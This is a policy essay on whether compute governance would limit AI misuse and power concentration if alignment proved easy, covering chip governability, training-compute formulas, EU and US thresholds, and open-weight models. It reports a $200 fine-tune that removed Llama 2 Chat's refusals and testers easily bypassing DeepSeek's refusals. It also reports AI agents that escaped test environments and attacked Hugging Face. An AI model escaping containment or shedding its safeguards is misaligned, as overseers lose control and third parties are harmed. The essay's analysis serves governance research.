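# Does Compute Governance Limit Misuse and Concentrated Power if AI Alignment Proves Easy?

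## Compute governance and the dangers that remain when alignment is easy

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the term also covers the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute governance means observing, allocating or restricting compute to influence how people develop and use AI. Some forms of it already exist. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, the European Union imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, and several governments pay for public computing centres so that universities can do AI research at scale.

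The case for going further usually starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what the people in charge of it intend. If that problem is hard, and a future system might act against everyone's wishes, then the power to monitor or halt the largest training runs looks valuable. According to a broader argument, compute governance would be useful even if alignment proved easy, because it would also restrain people who use obedient AI to commit crimes or take power. That claim needs its own defence, since overseeing people who fully control their AI systems is a different task from overseeing a system that nobody controls.

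### What makes compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them after publication. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with a finite output, and any output one person is using is unavailable to others.

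They argue that large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in very large buildings with their own power and cooling. Their example cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also excludable because whoever holds them can stop others from using them, as a last resort by unplugging the network cable. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few firms make them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in figures from 2021 to 2023.

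Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these facts describe the industry at a certain date. They also concede gaps. For example, satellite images reveal most data centres but do not show whether the computers inside run AI or a payroll system.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways an overseer could use these properties. *Visibility* is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI, for instance through an international chip registry or by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. *Allocation* is steering compute towards some projects and away from others, through subsidies for academics, priority for defensive research, or a public reserve of chips that a government releases or withholds to change the pace of the whole field. *Enforcement* is making sure that rules are followed. A cloud company might demand an audit before it rents out a large cluster and cut the customer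 off after a violation. More speculatively, a risky training run might need joint approval from several parties, much as nuclear weapons have locks that no single officer can open.

The same report contains a blunt warning. Compute governance can also "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". A central authority over compute gives officials a lever on an increasingly important economic resource, gives companies a reason to capture the regulator, and creates stores of sensitive information that thieves will want. The main remedy that Sastry and colleagues offer is to leave small-scale computing alone. They note that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost no less than $100 million in 2024. (The chip speed and hourly price in their own footnote imply roughly five times as much, which only helps the point that no private individual operates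 at that scale.)

The nineteen co-authors disagreed about which of the measures were desirable, and several worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors, calls it healthy to suspect industry bias because of those OpenAI ties.

### Three formulas

Much of what follows depends on how much compute a given activity takes, and three rules of thumb are enough to estimate it. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Engineers count training compute in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

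Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips would need about 25 days.

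Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Only active parameters count towards the compute it takes, because some designs send each token through only part of the network. If all 70 billion parameters are active, a token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP and an answer of a thousand tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14. One of those chips could do that arithmetic in about half a second, but producing the answer takes longer because the chip must keep fetching the weights from memory. The training run used as much compute as 45 billion such answers.

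Memory for weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The example model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Running it takes some additional working memory.

So a model is conspicuous while a company trains it, but easy to overlook when one person runs a copy. According to estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected, inference already took most of the world's AI compute before 2024. But that total combines the use of millions of people, so one criminal's share is small.

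### What obedient AI does not solve

An easy-alignment world is one in which developers can cheaply and reliably make AI systems do what those in charge of them intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the developer of the Claude models, describes similar futures as "optimistic scenarios". In these, the training methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient for alignment, and catastrophe from a failure of safety techniques is very unlikely. The risks that Anthropic lists as remaining include intentional misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Supposing such a world does not imply that alignment is easy in the present one, and Anthropic itself warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

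*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why so much danger would remain even if AI systems were obedient. It calls a system aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system has no goals of its own that would lead it to overpower humanity, which reduces the danger of an AI takeover. But a person who wants to carry out a long and harmful plan needs a system that follows instructions reliably, so an aligned system would be more useful to them than a misaligned one.

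Two dangers remain even if alignment is easy. Misuse is deliberate harm by people whose AI system works as they intend. Power concentration occurs when a small group gains lasting economic, political or military control that others can no longer check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung classify both as misuse. This section separates them because the person who misuses a model is often an outsider who rents or downloads it, while the person best placed to seize power with AI may run the company or government that owns the data centre. Recent warnings of AI-enabled coups concern the second case.

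Their argument can be stated more exactly by letting A be the group whose goals the system serves. Nothing in the system's goals protects anyone outside A, and if the system is powerful enough, the members of A can use it to subdue everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that the argument fails by definition if A includes everyone whose interests count morally. They also consider a very capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse, which would probably succeed. They reply to both points that, in practice, customers rarely want an assistant that overrules them, and that some safety researchers deliberately aim for systems that people can correct and redirect, which also makes the systems easier to redirect towards bad ends. This reply seems especially right if alignment is easy, because a developer could then easily build a system that serves everyone or one that serves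 the board of directors, and technical difficulty would no longer affect the choice.

Companies train their models to refuse some requests. A chatbot that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen is departing from what its user wants, so refusal is a different property from alignment with an operator's intent. The two are usually called harmlessness and helpfulness, and a developer can train for either without the other. Obedience to the law is another separate disposition that someone has to choose to train. Even where refusal works well against misuse by customers, it does not constrain the developer, who can train it away.

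An open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, extends that power to anyone with enough hardware to run and alter it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish took Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model with extensive safety training, and trained it further to remove its refusals. They spent $200 and used one graphics processor, and afterwards the model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. It remained helpful, because the people retraining it wanted to keep it that way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use, concludes more generally that further training defeats controls inside a model, while controls on the platform that hosts it can persist. Those platform controls don't apply to someone running a model on a private machine.

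Progress in alignment may even make misuse easier, because methods for instilling good behaviour can also be used to instil bad behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the developers of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback from another model, who acknowledged that their work would make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Refusal training is therefore weakest when alignment is easy, which is when one would most like to rely on it. Compute governance may help here, since whoever controls the chips could stop a user when the model does not.

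### The insurance claim

The insurance claim is that compute governance is worth building because it helps whether alignment proves easy or hard. Spelled out, it needs at least these premises:

1. Nobody can be sure in advance whether alignment will be easy or hard, and institutions for overseeing compute take time to build.
2. If alignment is hard, overseeing compute lowers the risk that someone builds a system nobody can control.
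3. If alignment is easy, misuse and power concentration remain serious dangers.
4. People who cause those harms need compute, in a form that an overseer can notice, recognise and cut off.
5. The overseer's powers do not create a danger of similar size.

This section assumes that alignment is easy, so it doesn't need to examine the hard-alignment premise. The claim that misuse and power concentration would remain dangers is fairly well supported, for the reasons just given. The argument therefore depends mainly on the last two premises.

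Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come closest to stating the claim in print. They look for "uniform improvements", measures that lower the risk from misaligned AI without raising the risk of misuse, or the reverse. Among their candidates are customer checks, which require cloud providers to establish who rents their compute. They offer modest support for this, observing that believing such a measure works against one risk gives no clear reason to expect it to increase the other. They call the resulting preference for governance measures defeasible. The presumption is reasonable for a check on who rents ten thousand chips, but much weaker for measures that decide who may have advanced AI at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge this when discussing open weights, noting that keeping powerful models in few hands limits the number of people who can misuse them but also risks massive power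 concentration.

Opponents of broad restrictions start from that last worry. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes catastrophic misuse among the ways AI could go badly wrong, but still objects to interventions that reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced systems for "the blessed few". It accepts narrow safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. Someone with this view could accept every premise of the insurance claim except the last, and would then think that a strong compute authority is useful in one kind of disaster but helps to cause another.

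### Four questions for every case

Whether compute governance limits misuse or concentrated power in a particular case depends on whether the harm requires enough compute for someone to notice, whether the overseer can distinguish the harmful use from ordinary use and act in time, and who restrains the overseer.

Compute governance does little to prevent harms that don't require large amounts of compute. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance at its task with fewer than 10^23 operations of training, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A specialised model for designing pathogens might need no more. Better algorithms also reduce the compute required for any fixed level of capability each year. Sastry and colleagues respond that the best models at any given time will still need enormous clusters, so the effect of compute governance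 depends on whether a harm requires one of those models or only one that is good enough. Someone trying to seize power may need the best models to outmatch a government's own systems, while a fraudster can use last year's.

Spending more compute when a model is used further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can draft many answers and pick one, or reason at greater length before it replies. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that malicious users may turn to open-weight models, since these come closer to the leading closed ones and need no jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model out of its refusals). Heavy enough use of compute for inference might be noticed, but a limit on training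 alone would miss it.

An overseer who detects a large computation may still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. Heim and colleagues point out that a data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through. From this the operator can often distinguish training from inference, because a cluster that serves users has constant traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored nearby. The purpose of a run is harder to determine. Training a model to find software flaws may look exactly the same whether the customer is a security firm or a gang of extortionists. To tell the difference, an overseer has to read the customer's data or ask questions that the customer can answer falsely. The difficulty grows when the suspect is an executive whose company is entitled to use the chips.

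Cutting off compute quickly helps against some harms more than others. A cloud company can end a customer's access within moments, which may well stop a long training run or an attack that depends on rented machines. That does nothing about a pathogen design or model weights that somebody has already copied. In a seizure of power, the people who would order the cutoff may lose the authority to do so. For reasons like these, Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They also suggest that some controls may delay the spread of a capability more than prevent it, in which case their value depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

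Preventing misuse and preventing concentrated power conflict most over how to restrain the overseer, since a body strong enough to stop a determined criminal would also be useful to someone trying to seize power. Sastry and colleagues list several safeguards: statutory limits on what regulators may demand, judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. All of them depend on courts and legislatures that the overseer does not control. There is even less to rely on against a government that runs its own data centres. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms and finds none adequate when the operator is a highly capable state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked seven of them, but it is hard to see what technical device would do better against an operator who owns the chips, employs the inspectors and can change the law.

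## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Most of the compute rules that already bind AI developers use a threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. These laws allow developers to train large models but require them to assess the dangers, document their precautions and report serious incidents to the authorities. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the laws mainly provide visibility, with some enforcement.

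### What crossing each line triggers

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

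The European Commission can also classify a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Above a lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions lists the resulting duties as transparency, technical documentation and copyright compliance.

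California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, combines a higher compute threshold with a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also send the state a confidential summary, normally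 every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

California's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only companies above the revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, at $100 million or more, before it had much revenue. It would have to report a critical incident, but the Attorney General could not fine it under this clause for failing to do so.

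New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed an overhaul a few months later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the new text, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York goes further than California on ownership by requiring a large developer to file a statement every two years and, if it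 is privately held, to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

### Duties on developers, harm by others

All these duties fall on the company that trains the model. MultiState (2025) identified this as what made SB 53 unusual, since the law does not cover businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. Nor do the duties usually fall on a person who misuses a model, who is typically a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights. Altering a model does not seem to bring that person under SB 53, because California's definition of a frontier developer, on its natural reading, covers only people who themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations in training. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 on removing Llama 2 Chat's refusals, which paid for far fewer operations than the threshold.

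California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York shares, also leaves out much of what would worry people if alignment proved easy. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Obedient systems would seldom evade control. If a gang guided its AI through a cyberattack step by step, the gang would be supplying human oversight, so the definition, read literally, would not cover the attack. It would still cover help with the listed weapons, and attacks that somebody starts and then leaves running.

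New York's text also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which will often be true in cases of misuse.

The list does not include seizing power. Both state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and New York limits its definition of a developer to individuals and nongovernmental bodies. The European definition of systemic risk is wider because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It could plausibly cover a plan to capture a government with AI, but a company with such a plan would be unlikely to disclose it in its own risk assessment.

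### Enforcement in late 2026

Europe has the stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

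In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to follow, possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information. No criminal was directing the agents, so the incidents are weak evidence about misuse, but they were an early test of what the laws cover.

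European lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if the model got out and affected the European market. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is consistent with the statute's wording, which makes an incident reportable only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

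California's Attorney General does not seem to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 yet. The state thresholds may not last, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". California's laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit AI companies but do not require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, whereas Illinois does require audits.

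### Models below the lines

A capable model can fall well short of all three systemic or frontier thresholds. Take a language model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it requires:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) and less than 3 per cent of the American threshold (10^26 FLOP). At the chip speed that Sastry and colleagues assume, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would finish the run in about three and a half months. A model trained on the same number of tokens would need about 110 billion active parameters to reach the European threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the American one.

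The same formula gives approximate figures for some older models whose developers published their size and training data:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 30-billion-parameter example | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
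| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Evo 2 differs from the others because its tokens are letters of DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it in 2025 as a tool for predicting the effects of mutations and generating genetic sequences. None of the three laws sets a separate threshold for such models, but President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 did. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

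Training Evo 2 took about 22 times the compute set as the American threshold for biological models, but only about 2 per cent of the general threshold. Had the order survived, Evo 2's developers would have been subject to the reporting rule. As a precaution, they left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, though no threshold in force required them to.

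Lowering the general threshold would not solve this, because the laws also cover only certain kinds of model. In California, a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so a specialised biological model could be trained with more than 10^26 operations and still not count. Europe's systemic-risk rules likewise apply only to general-purpose models.

The biological threshold had weaknesses too. A hundred H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about 40 days, and if cost scales with compute, the run would cost between $100,000 and $500,000 at the prices implied by Sastry and colleagues' figures. Many harmless university projects might use that much compute, while AlphaFold 2 was trained with less. A hundred chips are also much harder to notice than ten thousand, so an overseer would depend largely on developers to report their own runs. Still, a threshold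 for one field can cover a model that falls below the general threshold by a factor of almost fifty, and the drafters had the clearest reason to worry about small models in biology.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

In the main defence of thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Because it also correlates with spending, a high threshold spares researchers and small firms. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and base the required precautions on the test results.

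In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of the training compute, by the estimates in the table. Better data and techniques applied after training can improve a model without adding much to the compute counted toward a threshold. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

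Much of this disagreement is about what a threshold should do. Heim and Koessler can accept most of Hooker's examples, since a first filter doesn't have to rank models by danger. If it flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and in Europe can contest the classification. But if it misses a dangerous model, nobody has a duty to test it, and the mistake may be discovered only after someone has been hurt. Hooker's examples are mostly relevant to missed models, which are the more serious mistake for misuse because a criminal can choose an untested model as long as it is good enough for the job.

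The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which partly answers this objection. But officials or scientists have to notice the model first, and the American laws have no equivalent power.

Ansari finds that European, American and British policy all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. In practice, then, compute thresholds have lacked the external verification that Heim and Koessler claim as an advantage. Their claim that compute is known early holds up better. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the European Act's recitals expect developers to know before a model is finished that it will cross the compute threshold, since training takes considerable planning.

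Most later work takes a position between those of the two papers. Ansari describes Pistillo and colleagues as sympathetic to thresholds but convinced that they must be paired with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues, who give the most technically detailed defence of the European threshold, limit their framework to training and treat enforcement at the point of use as an open problem.

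### Efficiency, distillation and inference

A fixed line becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated *h* at about eight months for 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after a little over two years and 2.7 × 10^24, the figure for the 30-billion-parameter model, after about three and a half. These times are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may not fall at the same rate.

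Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold applies to more and more models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions so that they still describe frontier AI.

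Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to monitor the newest capabilities without burdening everyone else, but it doesn't address misuse of older ones. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that could help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous because other companies have moved on to 10^27. Each increase would exempt models that regulators previously thought worth testing, and efficiency gains would make new models trained with the same compute more capable than the old ones. California's legislature recognized part of this problem. The AGORA text includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Article 51 instead requires the Commission to adjust its thresholds and criteria for algorithmic improvements where necessary, which could justify lowering the threshold as well as raising it.

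Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, exposes one of the better-known weaknesses of compute thresholds, because the smaller model may acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less training. New York's original act covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendments that brought the act into line with California's law removed this rule. Both laws' definitions now count the original training run and later modifications of the same model, but do not mention the compute used to train a separate model from which it learned.

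Compute used after training does not count toward the thresholds. Ansari compares the European Act, the repealed American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. Even heavy use takes little compute compared with training. The 30-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a billion tokens of reasoning and repeated attempts would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about one part in 45,000 of its training compute. Counting inference would therefore hardly change which models the laws cover, although the extra attempts might make a large difference to what a user could accomplish. A better rule would have to require testing each model with the amount of inference and the software tools that a determined user could afford.

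Researchers also debate how far training spread over many small sites limits rules of this kind.

### What thresholds can do against misuse

Thresholds are most useful when a dangerous capability first appears, because the first model to have it will probably be among the largest of its day and come from one of the few companies that the law already covers. The law can require that company to test for the capability before releasing the model and to protect its weights from theft. That could show governments what to prepare for and keep the capability from criminals until open models catch up.

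The American laws would add less if companies already did what they require. California's legislature found that the major developers voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. SB 53 makes those voluntary commitments mandatory and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law chiefly as a way to generate evidence for later policy while leaving companies to design their own precautions. On that view, the law's success depends on what officials learn from the reports, and they could receive very few incident reports because the bar for reportable incidents is high.

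These modest powers would be of little use to an official seeking to concentrate power, because a state that can demand documents and sue for $1 million cannot control how anyone uses their chips. But the same limits are a weakness when a test reveals a real danger. SB 53 requires large developers to protect their unreleased weights but does not prohibit them from publishing those weights. If tests showed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would decide under its own framework whether to release it, and the state could seek a fine if the company broke that framework. The Commission could restrict the model's access to the European market, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

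## Open-weight models on cheap hardware

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls on training compute can no longer restrict that model because its training is finished. The only compute that matters then is the hardware needed to run it, which a user may already own.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The company permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because copies can circulate on private machines. Safeguards inside the model remain, but they did little when AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in 2026. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused,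 but the testers easily got past the refusals.

Legitimate users value the same permanence. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. A way to recall published models, if someone invented one, would therefore make them less valuable to legitimate users.

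### The hardware a user needs

The memory formula gives a first idea of who can run what. For a model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each:

30 × 10^9 × 4 / 8 = 15 × 10^9 bytes = 15 GB

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has 32 GB of memory, so the model fits and leaves room for the working memory that longer texts need. The card is also fast enough. If all the parameters are active, it has to read 15 GB for each new token, and it can read about 1,800 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 120 tokens per second for a single user. At a more cautious 50 tokens per second, it would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, or roughly three million words.

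The best open-weight models need much more memory. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the leading American one in December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 550 GB, which is too much for 17 gaming cards. A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips would be enough, and customers can rent one by the hour. A cloud provider could in principle check those customers, but someone who runs a smaller model at home has no provider to check them.

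### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the lag for both kinds of hardware. Using results up to August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost less than $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks.

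For open models of any size, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test was generous, because it counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

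Epoch says even this may understate the gap, because closed companies don't always release their most capable systems and because open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the gap has not been shrinking.

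On hacking, however, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. AISI found that the leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a longer simulated attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

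AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do. Its lag estimate may not hold for the closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. Nobody can tell from earlier lags how long open models will take to match them.

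Tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided some early evidence in July 2026. AISI ran them with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models (CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 tasks, it never achieved the most severe kind of software exploit, which the strongest models managed in about half of the tasks. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access.

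The newest general figures are from 3 December 2026, when, according to Raschka, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Several flagship open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Raschka calculated these gaps from one index and included only publicly available models. The gaps also depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day for each day without a better open model.

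Together, the estimates suggest that someone with a rented server can use a model roughly as good as the best one on sale three to six months earlier, though the lag may be longer for difficult hacking. Someone with one gaming graphics card is probably at least six months to a year behind.

### What harmful campaigns require

A criminal doesn't necessarily need a recent model. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND estimated how much compute several kinds of AI-assisted fraud and manipulation would take. Puri began with data from a Hugging Face leaderboard on more than 5,000 open language models, each with an average score across six benchmarks. For any given date, Puri selected the models that exceeded a certain score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for a score of 35 per cent fell roughly tenfold in a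 year. (The access dates in the references suggest that the year ended around May 2025.) Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to benchmarks without making them as useful as their scores imply.

The second part of the study simulated four campaigns: fraudulent e-mails to a company's employees, fake sexual images for extortion, fraud with cloned voices, and a network of automated accounts posting about Brexit. Puri based each campaign on reported cases for realistic scale, divided it into the text, images and audio it required, and measured the compute needed to generate each on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri varied the model size and output length, then widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for unknowns. Much of the range for every campaign fell within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip, neither of which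 the United States restricted for export. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

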